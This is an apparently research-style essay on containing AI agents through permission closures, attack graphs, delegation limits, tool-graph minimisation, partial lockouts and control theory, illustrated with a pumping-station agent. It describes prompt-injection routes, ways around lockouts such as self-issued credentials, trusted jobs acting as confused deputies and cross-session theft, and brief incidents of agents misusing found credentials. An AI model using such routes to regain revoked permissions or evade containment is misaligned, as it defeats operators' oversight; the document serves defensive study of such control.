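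Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, prove a similar-sounding theorem, that no program can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. Their proof uses an agent that simulates a computer program and attempts a forbidden deletion only if the program halts. Their conclusion that static access control cannot govern agents goes too far, because if the system refuses the deletion, it doesn't matter whether the agent attempts it. Computing a closure doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

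### The take-grant model

A designer can also choose a small, fixed set of rules for passing rights around, as the take-grant model does. For that model, Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a method for deciding whether a subject can obtain a given right. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

The model represents a system as a graph. Its points are subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't. Arrows between them carry rights, including two special ones called take and grant. There are four rules:

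- If x has the take right over y, x can copy any of y's rights for itself.
- If x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
- A subject can create a new point and hold any rights over it.
- A subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose the pumping agent has the take right over a maintenance account that can change the alarm limits. The agent can take the right to change them. Rights can also flow the other way if both sides cooperate. The maintenance account creates a new object, such as a shared folder, over which it holds take and grant. The agent takes the grant right over the folder from the maintenance account and uses it to put its own right to run the pumps in the folder. The maintenance account then takes that right from the folder. Any take or grant link between two cooperating subjects therefore works in both directions, so a designer should not rely on the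 link's direction.

An algorithm checks whether x can obtain a right by looking for a subject or object that already holds it and a suitable chain of take and grant links from that holder to x. The search stays fast even though subjects can create unlimited new points in the graph. A new point is initially connected only to its creator, so it can relay rights but can't join parts of the graph that were not already connected.

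Bishop also gives a test for theft, in which x obtains a right without a grant from anyone who held it at the start. Theft requires that x can get the take right over a holder. In a modern system, permission to read another account's stored credential works much like a take right, so a designer worried about theft should look for such permissions first.

This speed requires a less detailed model. A subject with the grant right can pass on any right it holds, and the basic model can't express a rule such as "may pass on read access but not delete access". A doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concluded that an extended version of the model could find security flaws in existing systems. For a designer, the lesson is to build a permission system from a few fixed rules and to treat each additional kind of rule as a possible threat to the analysis.

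Information can also spread when no permission is transferred. If one program can read a secret file and write to a log, an agent that reads the log may learn the secret. A closure that covers only permissions will therefore understate what an agent can find out. Bishop handles this with separate rules for information.

### Attack graphs

Network security specialists compute closures to find out how far an intruder could get. They often present the result as an attack graph, which shows how each step of an attack makes later steps possible. Some steps need several conditions at once, and an intruder can reach some goals by more than one route.

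*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes an analyser that computes the reach of a set of permissions by applying 24 general rules to facts about machines, accounts, firewalls and known software flaws. Under one rule, if a network program has a flaw that lets outsiders run code, anyone who can connect to the program can act with its rights. In a simulated attack, an intruder takes over a web server and uses its connection to take over a file server. The intruder then alters programs stored there and gains access to a workstation when an employee runs one of them on it, a danger that no single fact about the workstation would reveal.

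MulVAL analyzed a network of 1,000 machines in 3.85 seconds and one of 2,000 in 15.8 seconds. It is fast because it only accumulates facts. Ou and colleagues assume that gaining a privilege never makes an attacker less able to do something else, so MulVAL doesn't have to examine the exponentially growing number of possible orders of events. This assumption may overstate an agent's reach, as when using one permission destroys the resource that another one needs, but overstating reach is safer than understating it when the goal is to bound damage.

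Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one of them let an outsider reach protected files. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They fixed the dangerous flaw and could leave the other three unpatched, which avoided restarting machines that had been running for months. Leaving those flaws would be a poor decision if an unreliable AI agent had an account there.

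An attack graph also shows where to cut a route. At the pumping station, the company could stop the agent from changing the alarm limits by revoking p4, or by making the trusted job ignore alarm limits in the configuration file. The second change removes the rule "p4 yields p3" and still lets the agent edit the other settings.

### Delegation between agents

Agents complicate the analysis when they hand work to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, such delegation cannot enlarge the blast radius. The proof concerns a chain in which a person gives a task to an agent, which may pass parts of it to further agents.

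Each agent in the chain has a scope, which includes the resources it may use. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both of them computes the new scope by keeping only what the delegating agent's scope and the new agent's role have in common. Each resource also has a blast value between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling on the total it may use up. Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius as

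BR = the resources in its scope whose blast value is at most (ceiling − amount already used).

For example, suppose the sensors have a value of 0.1, the pumps 0.3 and the backup store 0.8. An agent with all three in its scope has a ceiling of 0.9 and has used 0.2. It has 0.7 left, so its blast radius is the sensors and the pumps. It delegates to a second agent whose role covers the sensors and the backup store. The second agent inherits the 0.2 already used and can't have a higher ceiling than the first, so it has at most 0.7 left and can reach only the sensors.

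The proof repeats this argument at each step along the chain. Neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow, so each agent's blast radius is contained in that of the agent before it. The radius may stay the same, because the theorem allows an agent to pass on everything it has.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every delegation narrows the scope or leaves it unchanged.
- Each agent inherits the budget already used.
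- A resource has the same blast value for every agent in the chain.
- The software that enforces all this works and stays out of the agents' control.

An agent with a credential of its own that bypassed this software would break the last assumption.

Muruaga's formula for blast radius counts only the resources that an agent may use directly, while the definition based on closure also includes what the agent can affect indirectly. If an agent passes on p4, the formula counts the configuration file but not the alarm limits that the trusted job will change. If the new agent's permissions are a subset of the original agent's and the same rules apply to both, its closure is also a subset, so delegation can't enlarge the indirect reach either. A company still has to compute that reach to know how large it was to begin with.

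Muruaga's system also forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading private data and then sending a message outside. In 544 simulated data thefts, a complete list of forbidden pairs stopped every attack. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9 percent of the attacks succeeded. Splitting a theft across two sessions also worked, because the system starts a new record of actions each session. The protection lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for actions that required it.

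### A map of an agent's tools

In Muruaga's method, someone must specify the scopes and the forbidden pairs. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to derive much of the map automatically. They draw a graph in which each point is a tool, and add an arrow from one tool to another if the first returns the type of data that the second requires, or if test runs show a piece of text, such as a credential, passing from the output of the first to the input of the second.

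Suppose an attacker gains influence through one tool, for example by planting text in a log that the agent reads. PRISM follows the arrows from that tool through all the tools the agent has been given. The blast radius is then

BR = (high-risk tools reached) / (all high-risk tools),

where high-risk tools are those that can leak data or do something irreversible. PRISM looks for a set of tools that keeps this figure low for the attacker's best starting point while still letting the agent do its work.

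To learn which tools a task needs, PRISM removes them in test runs, much as *Aletheia* does with permissions. It also removes several tools together, so it can detect when a task needs at least one of two tools. In one case, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It didn't need the terminal, though its use of terminal commands in 31 percent of the runs would suggest otherwise. Without the terminal, it read copies of the logs in cloud storage and still finished. PRISM left the assistant only one high-risk power, the ability to create bug reports.

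Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools:

| | All tools | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tools available | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |

The choice of tools mattered as well as their number. When Luo and colleagues switched off the step that considers the attacker's best starting point, the blast radius rose to 27.3 percent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. In 486 separate attacks with planted instructions, agents carried out a high-risk action 6.1 percent of the time under PRISM and 58.2 percent of the time when they had all tools.

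These are good results, but the graph is not a reliable upper bound on what an agent can reach. Luo and colleagues compared it with what agents reached from 200 random combinations of tools and starting points. It covered 93.8 percent of the tools reached and missed some in seven cases. In all seven, a credential had passed from one tool to another in ordinary language, which the search for matching text did not catch. A hijacked agent may also call any tool it has with arguments the attacker supplies, even if no arrow in the graph leads to that tool. A cautious owner should therefore count every high-risk tool the agent holds, and use the graph to find further consequences.

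### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Critics of these methods correctly point out that a closure computed from known rules alone shows only known routes. It might correctly show that the pumping agent can't delete the live database, and the next day someone might discover a flaw in the database software that lets any user do so. But an analyst can also add hypothetical flaws to the map and see what they would allow.

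Ou and colleagues used MulVAL to test the effect of hypothetical flaws. MulVAL assumes that a program has a flaw, recomputes the attacker's reach, and repeats this for every program or every pair of programs. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, testing all the flaws one at a time took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds.

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, turned the idea into a measure. A zero-day flaw is one that the defenders don't yet know about. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how likely each flaw is. They count how many different ones an attacker would need:

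k = the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws on any route to the harm.

In their example, an attacker outside a small network wants full control of an inner machine. A firewall blocks direct connections to it, but the attacker can connect to an outer machine. Both machines run the same remote-login program. If the outer machine accepts logins from anywhere, the attacker needs only one flaw in that program, which works first on the outer machine and then on the inner one, so k = 1. If the outer machine accepts logins only from approved addresses, the attacker needs a second flaw to get around that restriction or to find another way in, so k = 2. Neither version of the network has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph would show them as equally secure.

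The same count works for the pumping station. Suppose the agent holds only p1 and p8, and the company wants to keep it from changing the alarm limits. A flaw in the pump-control software might let the agent edit the configuration file, which adds the rule "p1 yields p4". The trusted job then changes the limits without a second flaw, so k = 1. If the company changes the job to ignore alarm limits, this route also requires a flaw in the job, making two in total. But if both programs use the same faulty component, one flaw may be enough for both steps.

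Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, but Wang and colleagues give a practical way to check whether every route needs at least some small, fixed number of flaws. They also warn that familiar improvements do not always help. In the version of their network with restricted logins, replacing one of the login programs with a different product would not raise k, because no shortest route uses that program twice.

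Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the measure assumes a complete attack graph, so a forgotten connection can still make k too high. The measure also treats all flaws as equally hard to find. Needing two flaws offers less protection against an agent that is good at finding them than against one that finds them by accident.

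An analyst should also assume that the software that enforces the permissions has a flaw. If one program checks every request from every compartment, a flaw in it may open all the compartments. In that case k is 1 for every harm that depends on those checks, however the company has divided the permissions. Raising k requires a barrier that doesn't depend on the same program, such as the station's float switch.

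## Which combinations of permissions stay dangerous after a partial lockout?

An operator who begins to distrust an agent may want to revoke some of its permissions and leave it running. The agent remains dangerous if the permissions it keeps include a combination sufficient to cause harm, or allow it to restore one. The number of permissions revoked is therefore a poor guide to whether this is safe.

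### Minimal dangerous sets and fault trees

A set of permissions is dangerous for a given harm if its closure contains everything the harm requires. A dangerous set is minimal if it has no unnecessary members. Adding permissions never shrinks a closure, so any set that contains a minimal dangerous set is also dangerous. A short list of minimal sets can therefore describe a very large number of dangerous ones.

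Let M₁, M₂, …, Mₘ be all the minimal dangerous sets among the permissions an agent holds, and let L be the set of permissions the operator revokes. The lockout works exactly when

L ∩ Mᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that L includes at least one member of every minimal dangerous set. If L misses one of these sets entirely, the agent still holds the whole set and can cause the harm. If L includes a member of each, the retained permissions contain no minimal dangerous set. They can't be dangerous, because discarding unnecessary members one at a time would shrink any dangerous set to a minimal one.

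Safety engineers have long used the same idea to study accidents. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. It joins failures with "and" where the accident needs all of them and with "or" where any one is enough. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the accident and has no unnecessary members. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of a reactor that receives water through one valve from either of two pumps. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}.

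The handbook also defines a minimal path set as a group of parts, again with no unnecessary members, that guarantees no accident as long as they all work. In the example, the valve and either pump form such a group. The equivalent for permissions is a lockout that works and revokes nothing unnecessarily.

The comparison does not hold for probability. Parts often fail independently, so engineers can multiply their failure probabilities. In the handbook's example of a pressure tank that may rupture, one relay that can cause the rupture by itself has a failure probability of 3 in 100,000, while the most likely pair of failures has a probability of 1 in 100 million. But an agent that holds three permissions can deliberately use all three about as easily as two. The large size of a minimal dangerous set therefore gives little protection against a hijacked agent that holds every permission in it.

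The pressure tank example also shows how easily an analyst can miss a set. According to the handbook, students often go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch that should stop the pump, and so overlook the relay. An analyst who goes straight from a burst pipe to the alarm settings could likewise overlook a configuration file.

### A lockout at the pumping station

With all eight permissions, the pumping station's agent could burst a pipe without anyone noticing if it raised the alarm limits (p3), closed the outlet valve (p2) and ran the pumps at full speed (p1). It could also cause permanent data loss by deleting the backups (p6) and the live database (p7).

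The station's two rules add other ways to cause these harms. Editing the configuration file (p4) yields p3, and issuing credentials for the backup store (p5) yields p6. In the notation of fault trees, with a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or",

unnoticed burst = p1 · p2 · (p3 + p4)

permanent data loss = (p5 + p6) · p7.

Multiplying these out gives four minimal dangerous sets: {p1, p2, p3}, {p1, p2, p4}, {p6, p7} and {p5, p7}.

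Revoking p1 and p7 works, because each of the four sets contains one of them and no rule lets the agent regain either. Revoking p3 and p6, the most suspicious-looking permissions, does not work, because the agent can edit the configuration file, wait for the trusted job to apply it, and issue itself a new credential for the backup store. It can then use all eight permissions again.

| Revoked | Dangerous sets left intact | Work the agent can still do |
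|---|---|---|
| p3, p6 | {p1, p2, p4}, {p5, p7} | Run the pumps and the valve |
| p1, p7 | None | Move the valve |
| p2, p7 | None | Run the pumps |
| p3, p4, p7 | None | Run the pumps and the valve, with alarm limits it can't change |
| p3, p4, p5, p6 | None | Run the pumps and the valve, and manage the live database |

The lockouts that work have different drawbacks. If the agent loses p1, somebody else has to run the pumps or the town will lose its water. Revoking p3, p4 and p7 keeps the station running normally, but the agent can still burst a pipe and set off the alarm, so this option is only suitable if someone will respond in time. Revoking p8, the permission to read the sensors, would prevent neither harm because p8 belongs to none of the four sets. The agent would still run the pumps, but without sensor readings.

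### Why the smallest lockout is hard to find

A sufficient lockout must remove at least one permission from every minimal dangerous set. Finding the smallest such lockout is called the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Eight permissions allow only 256 possible lockouts, which a computer can check instantly, but 60 allow more than a billion billion.

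The list of minimal dangerous sets can also be very long. If a harm has 20 requirements and an agent can meet each with either of two permissions, there are more than a million such sets. Yet revoking both permissions for any one requirement would disable every set.

Jha, Sheyner and Wing proved the corresponding result for computer networks in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. They showed that finding the smallest set of attack steps a defender must block to keep an intruder from a goal is equivalent to the hitting-set problem, with an attack graph as a compact description of the list of sets to hit. Checking a proposed set of steps to block is much easier. The defender deletes those steps from the graph and sees whether the intruder can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. An operator can check a lockout in much the same way, by computing the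 closure of the retained permissions.

In one example, an intruder wants full control of a database machine and has four kinds of attack step available. The intruder needs three of them, so blocking any one of those three stops the attack. Blocking the fourth, which exploits a flaw in a remote-login program, does not stop the intruder, but the network's intrusion detector will then raise an alarm. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly someone responds, as it does with the pumping station's alarm limits.

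When an exact answer would take too long, a simple approximate method is to revoke the permission that belongs to the most unbroken sets, and repeat until none are left. Jha and colleagues give a bound on how far this greedy method can miss the best answer. If d is the largest number of sets that share a single permission, the method revokes at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

times as many permissions as necessary. At the pumping station d = 2, so the bound is 1.5. The method might revoke p1 first, which breaks two sets, and then p7, which breaks the other two. This happens to be one of the smallest possible lockouts. If d = 100, the method could in theory revoke about five times too many permissions.

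Revoking too many permissions is safer than revoking too few if the agent's work can wait. The smallest lockout may not be the best one, since p1 alone could matter more to the town than p3, p4 and p5 together. An operator can instead weight each permission by how much it matters and look for the lockout with the lowest total weight. Finding it exactly is at least as hard as finding the smallest lockout, but the greedy method still works if it picks the permission that breaks the most sets relative to its weight.

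### When several parties share the permissions

A company that divides permissions among several people or agents also has to check whether a small group of them could cause harm together. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri studied how hard this check is in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. They define a separation-of-duty policy as a list of the permissions a sensitive task needs and a number k, with the rule that no group of fewer than k users may together hold every permission on the list.

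In one example, a company buys goods in four steps: placing an order, checking the invoice against it, confirming delivery, and authorising payment. The company wants the whole task to require at least three people, and nobody to be able to both order and pay. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and in quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Neither can both order and pay, but together they can complete all four steps, which violates the three-person requirement.

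Many companies try to prevent this with rules about roles, such as "nobody may belong to both the warehouse and finance". Li and colleagues proved the following results:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can any single user do the whole task? | Easy: check each user |
| Does the whole task always require at least k users? | coNP-complete if k can be large |
| Does any user hold roles that the rules forbid together? | Easy: check each user |
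| Do the rules ensure that no single user can ever do the whole task, however the company assigns roles? | coNP-complete |

A "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem has a short proof, but every known method for confirming "yes" answers takes exponential time in the worst case. Here, the proof that a division of permissions has failed is a group whose members together hold every permission. Confirming that no such group exists may mean checking many groups. With 100 users, ruling out every single user takes 100 checks, but ruling out every group of five takes about 75 million.

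Rules about roles are hard to verify even when they only forbid pairs of roles, because several roles may carry the same permission. A user who wants every permission on the list has to find a role for each without combining two forbidden roles, which is as hard as solving a general logic puzzle. Li and colleagues note that programs for such puzzles often work well in practice. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results for a newer system of access control, in which permissions depend on attributes of users and resources. They found that the safety question is coNP-complete there too, and that real examples of mutually exclusive attributes bring their improved algorithm close to its worst case.

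A company with a handful of agents can easily check that no single agent holds a minimal dangerous set, and five agents form only ten pairs to check. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) recommends such an analysis before deployment, to find permissions that are dangerous when combined across departments and therefore need an approval step or a narrower scope.

However, Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never yields another. At the pumping station, an analyst must first compute the closure of each agent's permissions, which is the set of permissions the agent holds plus any it can gain from them. For a pair of agents, the analyst must compute the closure of their combined permissions, because some rules may require one permission from each agent to yield a new one.

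A policy can also fail when someone holds two conflicting permissions at different times. In another of the paper's examples, Bob places an order and then loses the right to order. The company later gives him the right to authorise payments, and he authorises the payment for his own order. A check of his current permissions would find nothing wrong, because he never held both at once.

Revoking permissions doesn't undo what the agent has already done with them. Suppose the pumping agent raised the alarm limits last week, and today the operator revokes p3 and p4 but leaves p1 and p2. The limits are still too high, so p1 and p2 are now enough for the agent to cause a burst unnoticed. The operator also has to restore the limits and cancel any credential the agent has issued to itself.

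### Combinations that recur

Few operators will have a complete list of minimal dangerous sets when an agent starts to misbehave. But some combinations of permissions are dangerous in almost any system, and an operator can look for them immediately.

One dangerous combination is permission to request an action and permission to approve it, which defeats separation of duty. Instructing the agent to seek approval is a poor substitute. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), most dangerous operations still went through when that instruction was the only safeguard. Having a second agent approve requests doesn't help either if the two can approve each other's requests.

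In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends tying each approval cryptographically to a single request, for example through a fingerprint reader on a person's own device, so that the agent can't fake an approval or reuse an old one. Agents could propose new tools and permissions for themselves, but only a person could accept them. McKerchar would require such approvals only for rare and irreversible actions, so that people don't grant them carelessly.

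Deleted data can usually be restored if backups survive. An agent that can also delete the backups can make the loss permanent, as nearly happened to PocketOS. The rights to shorten the backups' retention period and to destroy their decryption key are dangerous for the same reason. Revoking all these rights still lets the agent manage live data, which may include deleting old records.

Permission to write something that a trusted program will act on is easier to miss, because the dangerous authority belongs to the program and doesn't appear in the agent's account. Such a program can become a confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics. Users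 could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave it the extra right. The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the directory, and had no way to specify which to use. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler would then use that capability to write the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler write debugging output to it.

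The trusted job at the pumping station is a confused deputy too, since it uses its own rights to apply whatever the agent writes. Revoking permissions from the agent's account doesn't change the job's rights. An operator should list everything the agent can still write and find out which programs act on it, which might include start-up scripts, scheduled jobs and the systems that install new software.

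Other AI agents belong on that list. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) calls language-model agents "confused deputies by construction", because they act on instructions in ordinary language that may come from an attacker. An agent that has lost the right to open a valve may still be able to write a work order that persuades another agent, with a valid credential, to open it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential does not establish which actions the owner has authorised, and that a security team must also verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

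The pumping station illustrates another common combination, control over both an actuator and the alarm that monitors it. Most alarms only give a person time to act, and an agent that can change an alarm's limits can use up that time by delaying the warning. It is usually better to revoke permission to change the alarm settings than control of the actuator, since an agent rarely needs to change those settings to do its daily work.

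The right to issue credentials is dangerous in combination with almost any other permission, because an agent can use it to restore permissions that the operator has just revoked. A new credential may also keep working after the operator disables the account that issued it. The danger depends on which credentials the agent can issue. At the pumping station, p5 covers only the backup store, so it threatens the data but not the pipes. A right to issue credentials for every system would by itself be a minimal dangerous set for both harms. McKerchar recommends treating any change to an agent's tools or to the scope of its credentials as a high-privilege action, because such a change affects everything the agent does afterwards.

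### Command shells and lists of banned names

A command shell lets an agent run almost any program on a computer by typing commands. It can replace many narrower tools, so removing those tools may achieve very little if the agent keeps the shell.

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) examined partial lockouts of a commercial coding agent with 143 tools. The agent sorted its tools by ten kinds of effect. For each kind, Takashita worked out whether the effect would still be possible if an operator removed every tool that had it except the shell. Five of the ten remained possible through the shell: writing files, starting programs, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets stored in the agent's environment.

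The other five, which included publishing material and messaging people, became impossible because the shell lacked the necessary credentials. That protection would disappear if the agent found a suitable credential in a file, as the PocketOS agent did. Removing only the shell eliminated just one kind of effect, reading secrets, because other tools could produce the remaining nine. To stop the agent from writing files, for example, an operator would have to remove the shell and every file-writing tool.

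Takashita found a similar weakness in a program for trading shares. Its AI component was not supposed to place orders, and a test enforced this by searching one source file for banned names. The list was out of date, because it included a name that appeared nowhere in the program and omitted the functions that placed orders and sold shares. Takashita replaced the test with a reachability check, which computes a closure over functions instead of permissions. It starts from each point where outside input enters the program and follows every function call from there.

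Takashita compared a reachability check with a list of banned names by adding eight security holes to a copy of the program. In one, the AI component called the order function under a different name. In another, it reached the function through a helper it was allowed to use. The reachability check caught all eight, and the list caught two.

The check did worse at first on a second program, a note-taking application with 38 entry points. It found only three of the 11 entry points that could reach a dangerous function, because it did not recognise one way of sending messages between parts of the program or one way of naming software modules. After Takashita fixed both problems, the check found all 11. A reachability check can therefore make a program look safer than it is until someone has tested the check on the kind of code it will examine.

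These results come from one author who built both programs and planted the holes. The inventory of tools covers one session, relies on the agent's own reading of the tool descriptions, and doesn't account for any permission checks on individual calls, so the exact counts may not apply elsewhere. But an owner can easily find out whether another agent has the same problem by checking what its shell can still do after the named tools are removed.

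### Three-part rules for agents

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a widely cited rule against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that tell the agent to find the data and send it out. The attack needs all three, because without untrusted content the attacker can't give the agent instructions, without private data there is nothing to steal, and without outside communication the data can't leave.

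An agent's ability to send data out is easy to underestimate. If the agent can load an image from a web address, it can send data by including it in the address. It can do the same with a link it shows the user, if the user clicks it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent.

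| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change anything |
| Main harm in view | Theft of data | Theft, unwanted actions and disruption |

The Rule of Two's broader wording matters for physical systems. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance report, and the pumping agent reads it and closes the outlet valve. The Rule of Two covers this attack because the agent has read untrustworthy text, has access to a sensitive system and can change its state. The lethal trifecta does not cover it because no private data has leaked.

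Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and hold a customer's private details if a person confirms every booking. A research assistant may read the web and send requests to any site if it runs in an isolated browser without private data. A coding agent may change live systems if it reads only material from trusted authors.

Both rules rely more on removing a capability than on detecting attacks. Willison is sceptical of filters claimed to catch 95 percent of planted instructions, and McKerchar cites a test of 12 defences in which human attackers got past every one. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns the trifecta into a fixed filter, much like the rules against risky pairs that Noyan tested.

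The same paper shows why the combination is hard to avoid. Its example is an agent that looks up a newly reported software flaw online and checks whether the company's AI training system is affected. The request is reasonable, but it may give one agent access to both the internet and the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. McKerchar thinks the most useful agents tend to need all three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule, such as background work that nobody is available to supervise.

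Another weakness is that the rule applies only within one session. Li and colleagues object to similar rules for human users because someone can use one role, log out, and finish the task in another. The objection is weaker for planted text, since a new session starts without the text the agent read before. But McKerchar points out that an agent with a lasting memory can save a planted instruction and load it in every later session. An unwanted aim from the model's training would be present in every session even without such a memory.

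Neither rule is enough to decide which permissions to remove in a partial lockout. Exposure to untrusted content gives an attacker a way to take control of the agent, but an agent that already misbehaves for another reason can do harm with the other two properties alone. Cutting off a suspect agent's email therefore doesn't make it safe to leave its other permissions in place. Meta says that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges. A pumping agent that reads only trusted sensors and messages from its own operators would satisfy the Rule of Two even if it held all eight permissions, and therefore all four minimal dangerous sets.

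## What can a controller still do with the actuators it keeps?

After a partial lockout in a physical plant, a suspect controller may keep some actuators while trusted controllers operate the rest. The trusted controllers may be able to cancel whatever the suspect one does, depending on how strong their actuators are and which parts of the plant those actuators affect.

### The Nauka misfire

In 2021, the International Space Station lost attitude control, the ability to hold its orientation, for 45 minutes. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) attributes this to a software failure that fired the thrusters of Nauka, a newly docked laboratory module. Other thrusters on the station pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Padmanabhan and Ornik,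 2025) reports that the station rotated by up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns.

Bouvier and Ornik call it a partial loss of control authority when some actuators stop following commands and may do anything within their normal range. The description also fits actuators that an AI agent keeps after a lockout, since the agent can run them at full power and change its commands quickly.

Older control methods handle this situation poorly. Fault-tolerant control usually assumes a faulty actuator is stuck or weakened. Robust control assumes disturbances are much smaller than the controller's inputs. Adaptive control estimates how the plant has changed, but its estimates may never settle if the lost actuators keep changing what they do.

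### A model with two controllers

Bouvier and Ornik describe the plant with the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw.

Here x is a list of numbers describing the plant's state, such as how far the water in a tower is above its target level. The trusted controllers choose the inputs u, and the misbehaving controller chooses w. The matrices B and C give the effect of each input on each part of the state. The term Ax describes how the state changes by itself, as when a warm room cools. Every input lies between −1 and 1, which stand for full power in opposite directions.

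The trusted side uses sensors on the lost actuators to measure w at each moment and can adjust u immediately, but it doesn't know what w will be later. The plant can recover if, for every possible w, the trusted side can bring x to the target state, zero.

To find out, Bouvier and Ornik compute how much authority is left after the trusted side has cancelled the worst that w can do. They define

Z = all z such that, for every allowed w, some allowed u gives Bu + Cw = z.

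The trusted side can produce any net effect z in Z whatever the other controller does, because it can supply the difference between z and Cw. If the lost actuators can produce even one effect that the trusted ones can't match, Z is empty.

A theorem that Hájek published in 1974 then removes the opponent from the problem. The trusted side can bring the plant to its target at time T against every w exactly when a single controller could do so in the simpler system

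dx/dt = Ax + z, with z chosen from Z.

### The condition for recovery

If Z contains at least a small push in every direction, recovery is possible from any starting state exactly when no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. The eigenvalues describe how deviations grow or shrink without any input, and a positive real part means that some deviation grows.

For example, in the system dx/dt = x + z, suppose the controller can set z to anything from −1 to 1. If x starts at 0.5, the controller can bring it back to zero. If x starts at 2, it grows at a rate of at least 1 even when the controller sets z to −1.

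Recovery may also be possible if Z contains pushes in only some directions, because one part of the state can affect another. A thruster directly changes only a spacecraft's velocity, but the velocity then changes its position. Let M be a matrix whose columns span the directions in Z, and let n be the number of state variables. The general condition is that

- the matrix [M, AM, A²M, …, Aⁿ⁻¹M] has rank n, so the leftover pushes can reach every part of the state directly or through A; and
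- no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part.

Bouvier and Ornik also list a condition on the eigenvectors of A, but the rank condition already implies it when every actuator can push equally hard in both directions.

Reaching every state, and not just the target, requires every eigenvalue to have a real part of exactly zero. Most systems don't meet this stricter condition. For instance, a weak heater can't bring a room that cools by itself to a very high temperature. But an operator who wants to return a plant to normal doesn't need to be able to reach every state.

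### Three small cases

The following cases have no drift, so A is zero and only the inputs matter.

| System | Trusted push | Lost push | Left over | Can it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = 3u + 2w | −3 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 | Yes, at one fifth of normal speed |
| dx/dt = 2u + 3w | −2 to 2 | −3 to 3 | Nothing | No |
| dx₁/dt = 3u, dx₂/dt = w | −3 to 3 on x₁ | −1 to 1 on x₂ | Nothing | No |

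Suppose x is how far the water in a tower is above its target level, in centimetres, and each controller can both fill and drain the tower. The water starts 10 centimetres too high. In the system dx/dt = 3u + 2w, the two controllers together can lower the water by 5 centimetres a minute and reach the target in two minutes. If the suspect controller fills the tower at full power instead, the trusted one can still lower the water by a net 1 centimetre a minute and reach the target in ten minutes.

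With dx/dt = 2u + 3w, the suspect controller can make the water rise by at least 1 centimetre a minute just by holding w at 1, however hard the trusted side drains.

In the last system, x₁ and x₂ are the levels in two separate towers. The trusted side has three times as much authority as the suspect controller, but none over the second tower. A larger pump at the first tower would not help, but a strong enough drain at the second would. Total authority is therefore a poor guide to safety. Similarly, counting revoked permissions is a poor way to judge whether a minimal dangerous set remains.

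Bouvier and Ornik (2020) prove in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* that a system without drift can survive the loss of any one actuator only if it has more actuators than state variables. For example, if a system has three state variables and three actuators, losing one leaves two actuators, which can't push the state in all three directions.

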